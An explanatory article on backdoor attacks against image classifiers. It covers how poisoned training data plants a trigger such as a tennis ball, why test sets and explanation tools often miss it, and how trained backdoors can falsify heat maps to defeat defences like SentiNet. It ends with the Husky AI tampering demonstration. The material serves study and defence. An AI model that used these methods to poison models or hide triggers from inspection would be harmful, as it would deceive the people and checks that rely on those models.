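# Backdoors in image classifiers: how a chosen object can make a trained model misclassify, and what this means for models trained by others

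## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "wolf" and "husky". These models sort wildlife photographs by species, recognise traffic signs for cars and match faces at entrances. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside the model that changes its output when a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the picture, and otherwise stays inactive. The trigger can be a coloured square that someone edits into the image file, or a real object in front of the camera, called a physical trigger. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give when the trigger is present.

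*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, and many researchers have since called them "trojans". A model can learn the backdoor's rule during training, as it learns everything else it does, so nobody has to program the rule in line by line.

### How training works

A digital picture is a list of numbers. MIT's *Introduction to Learning*, a textbook chapter on computer vision, represents it as a grid with three values at each point, for red, green and blue. The classifier combines these values with its own numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each label. A modern network has millions of weights, arranged in layers. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

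With only two labels a single score z is enough. Let a high score mean "husky" and a low one "wolf". The probability of "husky" is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so that a score of 0 gives 50%, and large positive or negative scores give probabilities close to 100% or 0%. A model that adds up weighted features into one score and applies this formula is a logistic model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that the score is the logarithm of the odds, which means that each extra point multiplies the odds of "husky" by about 2.7.

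Training is the search for good weights. The developer collects labelled pictures, starts from arbitrary weights and measures how badly the model does. The usual measure, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model gave that label 70%, the loss on the picture is 0.36; if it gave 30%, the loss is 1.2. This loss changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas a count of mistakes moves in jumps and is very hard to minimise. A computer can therefore work out the slope of the loss for each weight, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in that weight would reduce the loss. These slopes together form the gradient. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps.

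For a logistic model the slope has a simple form, which Jurafsky and Martin derive. For the weight on feature j it is

slope = (p − y) × x_j

where y is the recorded label (1 for husky, 0 for wolf) and x_j is the value of the feature in that picture. The bracket is the error signal: how far the prediction lies from the label. The second factor means that a picture in which a feature is absent puts no pressure at all on that feature's weight. Most of what follows depends on this formula.

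After training, the developer tests the model on a held-out test set, a collection of labelled pictures that were not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pictures it labels correctly. Measuring it is a good way to check whether the model has merely memorised its training pictures.

During training, the loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the recorded label, regardless of what the label means or which feature the model uses. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. Shortcuts arise even without an attacker, as when a classifier learns to predict the label "wolf" from snow. A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody planted. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features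 unless one makes some assumption about the attack. Anyone who searches a model for backdoors must therefore assume something about what they look like, and may miss them if the assumption is wrong.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is added to the input. Both halves of the "if and only if" matter. The triggered pictures must go to the target class, and all other pictures must come out as they would from an honest model. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic study of triggers in image classification, write this double aim as one sum that training minimises. In slightly simplified notation:

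total loss = Σ loss(f(x), y) + Σ loss(f(T(x)), t)

f is the model, x is a picture, and y is its correct label. T(x) is the same kind of picture with the trigger in it, and t is the target class. The first sum is over the clean pictures and is exactly what an honest developer minimises, while the second is over the triggered pictures.

Because the two sums have the same form, the attacker needs no special training method. The attacker can add pictures with the trigger and the target label to the training folder, and ordinary training will work on both sums at once.

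Three numbers describe an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attacker wants it to be the same as it would be without the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, counting only pictures from other classes. The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered.

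Researchers compute the attack success rate in different ways. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes it over the whole test set, while *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses only pictures from non-target classes. This restriction is useful because the unrestricted formula can count correct classifications as successful attacks. For example, suppose a model without a backdoor distinguishes wolves from huskies, and half of the test pictures show huskies. If "husky" is the target class and a trigger with no effect is added to every picture, the model will still label the huskies correctly, and the unrestricted formula will give a success rate of 50%.

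Abad and colleagues describe a trade-off in the poisoning rate, which is the share of training pictures that an attacker alters. Altering more pictures makes the backdoor stronger and easier to embed, but it also disturbs the model's original task more, which may be noticeable. The published attacks they compare used rates from 0.5% to 50%, though a rate near the top of that range seems unlikely to go unnoticed. In their own experiments, the size of the trigger mattered more than the rate.

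In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives altered pictures false labels, such as labeling a picture of a wolf with the trigger as "husky". In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, and the attacker manipulates the pictures so that the model still learns to associate the trigger with the target class. A person who checks these labels against the pictures will find nothing wrong. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned pictures than dirty-label attacks.

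### A constructed example: 50 wolves and a tennis ball

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 photos of wolves and 1,000 of huskies. An attacker arranges for 50 of the wolf photos to contain a tennis ball and be labeled "husky". No other photo contains a ball. The ball is the trigger, "husky" is the target class, and the poisoning rate is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%.

Suppose the developer is training a logistic model that has already learned what wolves look like, so that a typical wolf scores −4, which is a 1.8% probability of "husky". The model also has a "tennis ball" feature, which is 1 if there is a ball in the image and 0 if not. The weight on this feature is still zero. By the end of training it has reached 9, so a wolf with a ball scores −4 + 9 = +5.

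| Photo | Recorded label | Score | Probability of "husky" | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wolf | wolf | −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| Wolf with ball, before the model has the rule | husky | −4 | 1.8% | −0.982 |
| Wolf with ball, after the model has the rule | husky | +5 | 99.3% | −0.007 |

Training finds the rule because of the photos in the middle row. The model is almost as wrong as it can be on a relabelled photo, so the error signal is 0.982, about 55 times the 0.018 on a typical clean photo. The 50 relabelled photos together produce a larger error signal than the other 1,950. Those other photos also have no effect on the weight for the ball, because the error is multiplied by zero when a photo has no ball.

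Training could also reduce the loss on those 50 photos by weakening the features that indicate "wolf". But the 50 animals look just like the other 950, so this would raise the husky score of all 1,000, and the model could not call the 50 huskies without calling the 950 huskies too. Before the model has the rule, the total loss over all 1,000 wolf photos is about 218. Without using the ball, the best the model can do is give every wolf a 5% chance of being a husky, which reduces the total only to about 199 and still classifies the relabelled photos as wolves. With a weight of 9 on the ball, the total is about 18.

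Clean accuracy, meanwhile, does not move at all. In a photo without a ball the new weight multiplies zero, and an ordinary wolf still scores −4. The attack success rate is close to 100%, because the ball tips any wolf that scored above −9 beforehand. (The 99.3% in the table is something else, namely the model's probability on one typical wolf.)

One simplification in the example is that it starts from a model that already recognises wolves. When a model is trained from scratch, all scores begin near zero and every photo has an error of about 0.5. The relabelled photos then have no larger errors than the others, but all 50 still push the same weight in the same direction. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, offers this agreement as the reason researchers had often seen networks learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, since the poisoned pictures all lead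 to one class and the clean ones lead to many. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) had reported the effect for all nine attacks it examined. *BackdoorBench* found it in most cases, but with the simple patch attack from BadNets the model sometimes learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a high attack success rate. Fast learning is therefore a common sign of a backdoor but not a reliable one.

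The other simplification is the ready-made ball feature, since a real model receives pixels. A linear classifier puts one weight on each pixel value, so the weights on the trigger's pixels play the role of the ball weight. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) shows these weights growing large in a poisoned classifier whose trigger was in the bottom right corner of the image. A deep network has to build its own detector for the trigger, but recent theory suggests that this does not make the attack harder.

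Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model small enough to solve exactly. Their data are two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in the trigger direction and flips their labels. When π is small, the α needed for the attack to work on a purely linear classifier grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. They then added one adjustable nonlinear feature to the model. Training tended to turn this feature towards the trigger, and because the feature responds to the square of what it detects, the required α grew only as π^(−1/4). Poisoning a hundred times fewer examples then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and small colour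 photographs, the attack also needed a weaker trigger against the network that learned its own features, at every poisoning rate. If this also holds for large models, the tennis-ball model, which is linear, overstates what an attacker needs.

The same analysis explains why the attack is hard to notice. In a real model, the poisoned examples slightly shift the boundary between the classes, which affects how the model classifies clean pictures. But to a first approximation, the shift helps one class as much as it hurts the other, so the loss of clean accuracy is proportional only to π squared. For 50 wolves in 1,000, π is 0.05 and π squared is 0.0025.

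Making the trigger stronger in the training pictures does not always help the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied logistic regression and related models in which the attacker can exaggerate the trigger during training but must use one of fixed strength afterwards, such as a sticker of limited size. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose and then fell. The same happened in a deep network, a ResNet-18, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The tennis ball example shows why. If the balls in the 50 training photos were enormous, so that the feature had the value 3, a weight of 3 would be enough to add the 9 points. An ordinary ball in front of the camera would then add only 3, so the wolf would score −1 and the classifier would still give "wolf" a probability of 73%. Flynn and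 colleagues also found that the most damaging triggers lie along directions in which ordinary pictures hardly vary, because the classifier has little evidence there to counteract the new rule.

### Why a test set fails to reveal it

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary photos contains a tennis ball, and that the developer tests the model on 500 ordinary photos. The probability that none of them contains a ball is 0.999^500, or 0.61. A ball next to a husky doesn't lower the model's score, because "husky" is the right answer. If half the photos show wolves, the probability that none of them shows a wolf with a ball is 0.78.

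If a test set of 500 photos does contain a wolf with a ball, the developer would see one more mistake among the model's ordinary ones, and accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points. A larger test set does not help. Five thousand photos would contain two or three wolves with a ball on average, and misclassifying them would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy is an average over all the photos, so a rule that applies to one in thousands barely changes it. To notice the backdoor, someone would have to go through the individual errors and work out what two or three of them have in common.

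Many developers make their test set by splitting off part of the data they have collected. If that data is poisoned, the test set contains images of wolves with tennis balls, labeled "husky". The backdoored model's predictions match those labels, so they are counted as correct. A model without the backdoor would classify the images as wolves and score lower.

According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US research programme on such attacks, the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, or it will set off the backdoor during tests or everyday use and arouse suspicion. Ideally, the attacker can also produce it at will. A tennis ball meets both conditions fairly well for photos of wolves, but it would be a poor choice for photos of pet dogs, where tennis balls are common.

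### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

A backdoor is planted in the model itself, whereas an adversarial example is an input crafted to make an untampered model fail. To make an adversarial example, the attacker studies or repeatedly queries an honestly trained classifier and works out a change to the picture, often too faint for a person to see, that makes the model assign it to the wrong class. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model beforehand and needs no calculation afterwards, because the attacker has already chosen the trigger, which can be an ordinary object such as a ball.

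Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor requires somebody to tamper with the model or its training. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker must control. An adversarial example requires control over the input alone, while a backdoor attack by poisoned data requires some control over both the training data and the later input. Wang and colleagues add that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others, while a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. This is a useful rule of thumb but not a definition, because by 2017 researchers had found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause a model nobody has tampered with to misclassify many different images. A photograph of a misread sign with a sticker on it is not enough to tell which kind of attack has happened.

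A developer can get rid of a backdoor by replacing the model with one from a clean source, but the new model will have adversarial examples of its own.

Not every kind of poisoning creates a backdoor. In what NIST calls availability poisoning, attackers alter the training data to make the model bad at everything, for instance by flipping labels at random. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually expose this attack because they drop sharply. A backdoor does not cause such a drop. Wang and colleagues also exclude plain mislabelling, such as training a face recogniser on pictures of Barack Obama labelled as Bill Gates. The model then misidentifies Obama every time, without needing a trigger.

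### Three ways in

An attacker needs some influence over the training or the finished model. There are three common ways to get it, and what the victim can inspect depends on which one the attacker uses.

Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom. Training a large network takes expensive hardware, so a company may send its pictures and a description of the model to a contractor and receive the trained weights. The contractor can add poisoned pictures, alter the training code or set weights by hand. The customer still has the original, clean data, but a backdoored model passes the usual acceptance test, which is reaching an agreed accuracy on a held-out set.

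The victim may instead download a pre-trained model, which another party has trained and published or sold for others to use or adapt. Adapting it usually means fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of new pictures, often for a new task. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who modifies a published model and posts it online as an "improved" version. The victim may never see the original training data, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor, according to TrojAI. Abbasi and colleagues describe how many later classifiers for different tasks can inherit the backdoor from a single compromised model.

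On the third route, the victim does all the training and the attacker supplies some of the data, as in the case of the developer with the tennis balls. The attacker has less control than on the other routes, and if other people assign the labels, only clean-label poisoning is possible. But attackers have many opportunities, because developers collect more training pictures from the internet than anyone can look through; TrojAI mentions data sets with a billion items. NIST reports that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets that developers use for training. Because the victim has the training data, they can filter it, and Abbasi and colleagues judge that filtering methods work against many attacks with false labels and visible patches. These methods are useless against a model whose weights somebody has altered. In that case the defender has to rely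 on provenance, the record of who made the model, from what, and whether its file has changed since.

It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. The documented cases it listed in March 2025 involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no image classifiers. However, victims would be slow to report an attack that leaves accuracy untouched.

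## The husky-or-wolf classifier that had learned snow

The classifier that predicted "wolf" from snow is a well-known example of a shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would notice the flaw, and whether a tool that explains single predictions would help. Such tools might also expose a planted trigger, and later researchers have tested them on models with backdoors.

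### A classifier made bad on purpose

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photos by hand, so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photo through the first layers of Inception, Google's pretrained image network, and trained a logistic model on the output. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, which capture a bright area at the bottom of a photo far more easily than the difference between a wolf's face and a husky's.

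The classifier learned to rely on snow because every wolf photo shifted the weights on the snow features towards "wolf" during training. The husky photos had no snow, so they never reversed that shift.

The classifier then labelled 60 more photos. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference.

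Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with explanations that marked the parts of the image that led to each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

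| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Some students might have spotted the snow anyway, since 12 had suspected it before seeing any explanation. The ten photos were also unusually informative because they included a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. If every wolf had stood in snow and no husky had, the classifier would have labeled all ten correctly.

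### How LIME explains a prediction

The experiment used LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME runs the classifier many times on altered copies of a photo. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to the classifier's weights.

LIME first divides the photo into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies, in each of which it greys out a random selection of segments, and records the classifier's probability for the label in question. Finally, it fits a simple linear model that predicts this probability from which segments are visible. The fit minimises

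Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability for it, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each hidden one. g(z′) is the linear model's estimate. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original photo, which makes the explanation "local". LIME also limits how many segments can have nonzero weights in the linear model, so that a person can understand the result. It then shows the segments with the largest positive weights and greys out the rest.

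Suppose a husky stands on snow, the classifier says "wolf", and the photo has only two segments. These invented numbers show what LIME might record:

| Visible | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 95% |
| Snow only | 93% |
| Dog only | 10% |
| Neither | 8% |

The linear model 0.08 + 0.02 × dog + 0.85 × snow fits all four rows exactly. The weight for snow is much larger than the weight for the dog, so LIME would highlight the snow. A real photo has too many segments for LIME to try every combination, so it samples them. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the full Inception network.

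Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", hiding segments cannot explain the label, because the tone covers the whole photo. And if the classifier's response is far from linear even for copies close to the original, no simple linear model will describe it faithfully. Measuring how well LIME's linear model fits the copies can warn of the second problem.

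### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can make people feel they understand a model better when they don't. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore returned to the husky-or-wolf task with a similar set of photos. As a stricter test, they had 242 online participants predict the classifier's answers on new photos.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones. Most groups also saw heat maps of the regions behind each answer while studying, but nobody saw any while predicting. The classifier was wrong on half of the photos, so a participant who just named the animal in each photo would do no better than chance.

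By the third round, participants without heat maps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly. Those with Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map from the network's late layers, predicted 84.1% correctly. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave a statistically significant benefit over the three rounds, and participants using them reached about 78% in the last. Occlusion covers one part of the photo after another and records how the output changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the photo. The six methods tested did not include LIME.

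Colin and colleagues also included a control that the 2016 experiment lacked. One group saw maps of generally eye-catching regions, unrelated to the classifier, and scored 61.4% in the third round. The benefit therefore came from what the real heat maps showed about the model, not just from having something extra to look at.

However, none of the six methods helped on photos of two fox species that a standard network often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the relevant evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know what about the ears matters. Snow is much easier because people can name the cause as soon as they see where the map points, and the same should be true of a tennis ball.

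### Why a planted trigger is harder to find than snow

The classifier learned to detect snow instead of recognising the animals, so it fails on any wolf without snow. The backdoored model in the earlier example learned the tennis-ball rule in addition to its task, so it fails only when a ball is present.

New data from another source can therefore expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, but it relied partly on words such as "Posting" in the message headers, and it scored only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). A model with a backdoor triggered by a tennis ball would pass such a test, because wolf photos from a new source are no more likely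 to include a tennis ball than the original ones.

Explanations also reveal the backdoor only when the photo contains the ball. If LIME explains the backdoored model's answer for a wolf with a ball, it will clearly highlight the ball, because hiding it brings back the label "wolf". For a wolf without a ball, the explanation will correctly point to the animal. The students in 2016 saw snow in the photos they inspected, but with balls as rare as in the earlier example, ten random photos would include a wolf with a ball only about 0.5% of the time.

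*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) criticizes much of the research on explaining models for relying on tools that work through a data set. These tools can only show how the model treats features that the data set contains, and an attacker will choose a trigger that the data set lacks.

A defender does have pictures with the trigger in two situations. A developer who trained on poisoned data still has the poisoned pictures, although they may be a tiny share of the total. A defender can also examine pictures as they arrive at a working classifier, and during an attack one of them will contain the trigger. It is therefore useful to know how well explanation tools mark a visible trigger.

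### When the trigger is in the picture

Explanations of a model's answers are usually hard to check, because nobody knows what the model relies on. With a planted trigger, researchers know exactly which pixels cause the wrong answer. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) put backdoors into 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, and tested seven explanation methods on photos with the triggers.

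They drew a box around the region that each method highlighted and scored it in two ways. Overlap is the area that the box shares with the trigger, divided by the area the two cover together, so that 1 is a perfect match. For the recovery rate, they restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the classifier went back to the correct label. In 18 of the models the trigger was a grey square with one target class. Averaging the published scores over these models gives:

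| Method | How it finds important regions | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Gradient of the output for each pixel | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, keeping only positive signals | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in a late layer, weighted by gradients | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The previous two methods multiplied together | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | Covers one window after another | 0.37 | 58% |
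| Feature ablation | Alters fixed groups of pixels | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | Hides random segments and fits a linear model | 0.43 | 82% |

LIME had the best average recovery rate, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. But its overlap was middling, and the recovery rate is inflated for methods that highlight too much, because a large enough box will always contain the trigger. For example, when the trigger was a small square in the corner, Grad-CAM on one network had a recovery rate of 100% but an overlap of only 0.16.

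Larger triggers were harder to remove. LIME's average recovery rate fell from 94% for squares 20 pixels wide to 67% for squares 60 pixels wide. This is a problem for the defender if the trigger is a real object, which may fill a large part of the photo. Some failures would also badly mislead a person. In one photo of a harvester, the heat map highlighted the hay, although an obvious yellow square had caused the wrong answer.

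Casper and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 methods on two networks. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in a photo without using the classifier. Most methods struggled to mark the trigger better than this baseline. LIME was modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat the baseline consistently, although occlusion had the lowest recovery rate in the table above. Lin and colleagues attribute occlusion's poor results on randomly placed triggers to its window moving in fixed steps.

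In a third study, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) disagree with both rankings. They criticise the common practice of deleting the features that an explanation marks and measuring how far the model's score falls. One of their examples is a model that detects vulnerable computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest cut its score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%. The damaged input was so unlike normal code that the drop in score was weak evidence of which words mattered.

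They therefore trained a backdoor into a model gradually and saved the model at regular intervals. If an explanation is faithful, the share of the trigger it marks should rise with the probability of the target class. In an example with an image classifier, the correlation was 0.98 for a plain gradient map and 0.61 for LIME. This is only one example, but together the three studies give no good reason to rely on any one tool.

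### Searching without a picture of the trigger

If no available picture contains the trigger, a defender can try to construct one. Feature synthesis starts from an arbitrary image or patch and uses gradients to change it until the model gives a chosen class a high probability. The model's weights, which gradients are used to adjust during training, stay fixed. A person then looks at the result and tries to work out what it depicts. Trigger inversion is a similar method that searches for a small change that pushes every picture into one class.

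Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on an ImageNet classifier with 12 triggers. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label any photo "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture over the whole photo. The other four were natural objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers used an object detector to find training photos that already contained, say, a fork, and relabelled them "cicada" without editing the images. Relabelling about 1 in 1,500 training photos was enough for each object.

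The natural objects were weaker triggers than the patches, with attack success rates of 31% to 43% compared with 92% to 98%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if they could compare the model with a version without the backdoor.

To test the methods, Casper and colleagues showed the synthesised images to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best methods, people chose correctly just under 50% of the time, but no method worked for the style triggers. Combining the images from all nine methods gave the best results overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

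This task was much easier than a real search. The researchers knew there was a backdoor and which class each trigger led to, and the participants had the right answer in front of them. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find.

One part of a public competition the following year removed the multiple-choice options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same network also contained four secret natural triggers, and that entrants could use any method to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Another part of the competition repeated the multiple-choice test, and one entry beat the previous record of 49%, though the style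 triggers remained hard to identify.

The competition shows that people can find an everyday object used as a trigger even when they have no picture of the attack. But both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean model for comparison. One of them, TextCAVs, measured how strongly each class responded to each word in a long list, and looked for words that got a strong response in the backdoored model but not in an ordinary ImageNet model, such as "carrot" for the class "drum". Someone who buys a specialised classifier will often have no clean model for the same task, and if they had one, they could use it instead. Two other entries, however, found three of the four triggers without relying on such a comparison.

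Competitions have since addressed the problem in other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest in which teams had to identify triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models, and says the subject needs further work.

### Backdoors that falsify the explanation

In all these experiments the attacker ignored the explanation tools. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, show what happens when the attacker trains the model to deceive them as well. An ordinary backdoor only requires the model to give certain labels. Noppel and colleagues added a term for the explanation:

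loss = (1 − λ) × label loss + λ × difference between the actual and the desired explanation

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. Many explanation methods are calculations on the model's weights, so a computer can work out how each weight affects the heat map and adjust the weights by gradient steps, as it does for the labels.

The attacker can also choose the explanation. In a "red herring" attack, the trigger changes the label and the heat map highlights something irrelevant. In a "full disguise" attack, the trigger changes the label, but the heat map looks the same as an honest model's heat map for the untouched photo. For example, when the trigger sits next to a dog, the classifier labels the photo "automobile" while the heat map still highlights the dog's head.

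Noppel and colleagues tested full disguise on CIFAR-10 against Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods. The attack success rate was at least 99.8% in every case. Clean accuracy was 91.9% before the attack and between 90.9% and 91.9% after it.

The disguise also defeated SentiNet, a defence that cuts out the region of an incoming picture that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean pictures. If the model then classifies those pictures differently too, the region probably contains a trigger. With an ordinary backdoor, the researchers could use SentiNet's measurements to tell pictures with the trigger from pictures without it at least 97% of the time. With the disguised backdoor, SentiNet cut out the wrong part of the picture, and the figure fell to at most 66.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

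Models designed to be open to inspection can also be attacked in this way. Prototype networks, for example, classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples that a person can look at, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) extends both the red herring and the disguise to these networks. An analyst can ask why the model rejected the correct class as well as why it chose the wrong one, and the answer may point to the trigger, so the attack shapes the explanations for all classes at once.

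Even a model without a backdoor can produce a misleading heat map if someone tampers with the picture. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) altered photos in ways that are hard to see, which greatly changed the explanations but not the predicted class. The attack doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, as a contractor or the publisher of a pre-trained model would, because disguising the backdoor requires adding a term to the loss. Someone who can only slip pictures into a data set cannot do this. The disguise also changed the weights more than an ordinary backdoor did, and a model trained to fool one explanation method did not generally fool the others. A defender could run several methods and look for disagreement, although Noppel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train against several at once.

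LIME may be harder to fool than the methods in their experiments, which all use the network's internal values. LIME measures only how the output changes when part of the picture is covered with a grey patch. If the backdoor depends on a tennis ball, covering the ball should bring back the correct label, whatever the heat maps show. An attacker might get around this by training the model to behave differently on pictures with grey patches, which rarely occur in ordinary use.

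## Backdooring a dog classifier: Husky AI and similar demonstrations

Husky AI is a small classifier that gives the probability that a picture shows a husky. Its other label, "not a husky", covers other dogs, people and objects. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi on *Embrace The Red*, built it in 2020 and then attacked it in several ways, including with a backdoor triggered by a purple dot. Husky AI is unrelated to the 2016 snow classifier.

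Two more teaching demonstrations date from the same year. In one, a logo makes the model classify cats as dogs. In the other, an image of a dog with glasses activates a backdoor that one model inherited from another. Rehberger's demonstration partly failed, which makes it the most instructive of the three.

### Changing a single number

According to Embrace The Red's *Husky AI*, Rehberger used Bing's image search to collect about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 other pictures. The finished network has 3.3 million weights and correctly labelled about 84% of the validation pictures, which were kept out of training.

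The attack in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* assumes an intruder who can overwrite the model file on the web server but doesn't have the training or test pictures. Rehberger first tried the crudest possible change. The last layer of the network multiplies each feature h_j by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias b:

z = Σ w_j × h_j + b

The score z then goes through the logistic formula to become a probability. The bias in Husky AI was −0.04. With a bias of 1, the model gave a picture that was not a husky a 0.08% probability of being one. With a bias of 100, Rehberger reports, the probability was 86%. (The two figures don't fit together. By the formula, a bias of 100 should have given practically 100%, and a bias of 10 would have given about 86%, so the 100 may be a slip.)

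This change is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The bias is the same for every picture, so raising it raises every score. If it is high enough, the model calls everything a husky. On a test set with the same mix as Rehberger's collection, its accuracy would then be 30%, and the owner would notice very soon.

### Training on a purple dot

Rehberger therefore decided to teach the model that any picture with a big purple dot in the lower right corner is a husky. He trained the finished model for 14 more passes on a single picture with the dot, labelled "husky". Pictures with the dot now scored higher, but so did pictures with a white background. An entirely white picture scored more than 70%.

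To correct this, Rehberger started again from the original model and added a second training picture, plain white and labelled "not a husky". After 25 passes over the two pictures, the model gave high husky scores to pictures with the dot, which surprised him. He reports scores for individual pictures but no attack success rate, so we can't tell how reliable the trigger was.

Most of the ordinary test pictures also scored higher than before. Rehberger had the validation pictures, which his imaginary intruder did not, and ran the tampered model on all 1,316 of them. Accuracy fell from the mid-80s to 71%, which means roughly 170 more mistakes. A model that always answered "not a husky" would have scored 70% if the validation pictures had the same share of huskies as the collection.

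The tampered model classified more than half of these pictures correctly, but its average cross-entropy loss was 0.695, slightly worse than the 0.693 it would have had by answering 50% to every picture. It must have given some wrong answers with very high confidence.

### Why two pictures do so much damage

Two pictures constrain the model's 3.3 million weights very little. An enormous number of settings give the dot picture a high score and the white picture a low one, and most of them don't detect purple dots. Training moves towards whichever of these settings is easiest to reach from the model's current weights.

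The earlier tennis-ball model shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an attacker takes the clean, trained model and trains it further on one photo of a wolf with a ball on a white background, labelled "husky". Three features have the value 1 in this photo: the ball, the white background and the wolf's appearance. The model gives the photo a score of −4, and the attacker wants +5.

The slope for each weight is (p − y) × x_j. The error (p − y) is the same for all three weights, and so is the feature value, so all three rise together, by 3 points each. The ball is the only feature the attacker cares about, but it gets just a third of the change. For any other picture x′, the score changes by

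change in score = c × Σ x_j × x′_j

where x is the training picture and c depends on how long the training lasts. The sum measures how much the two pictures have in common, so every picture that resembles the training picture moves with it.

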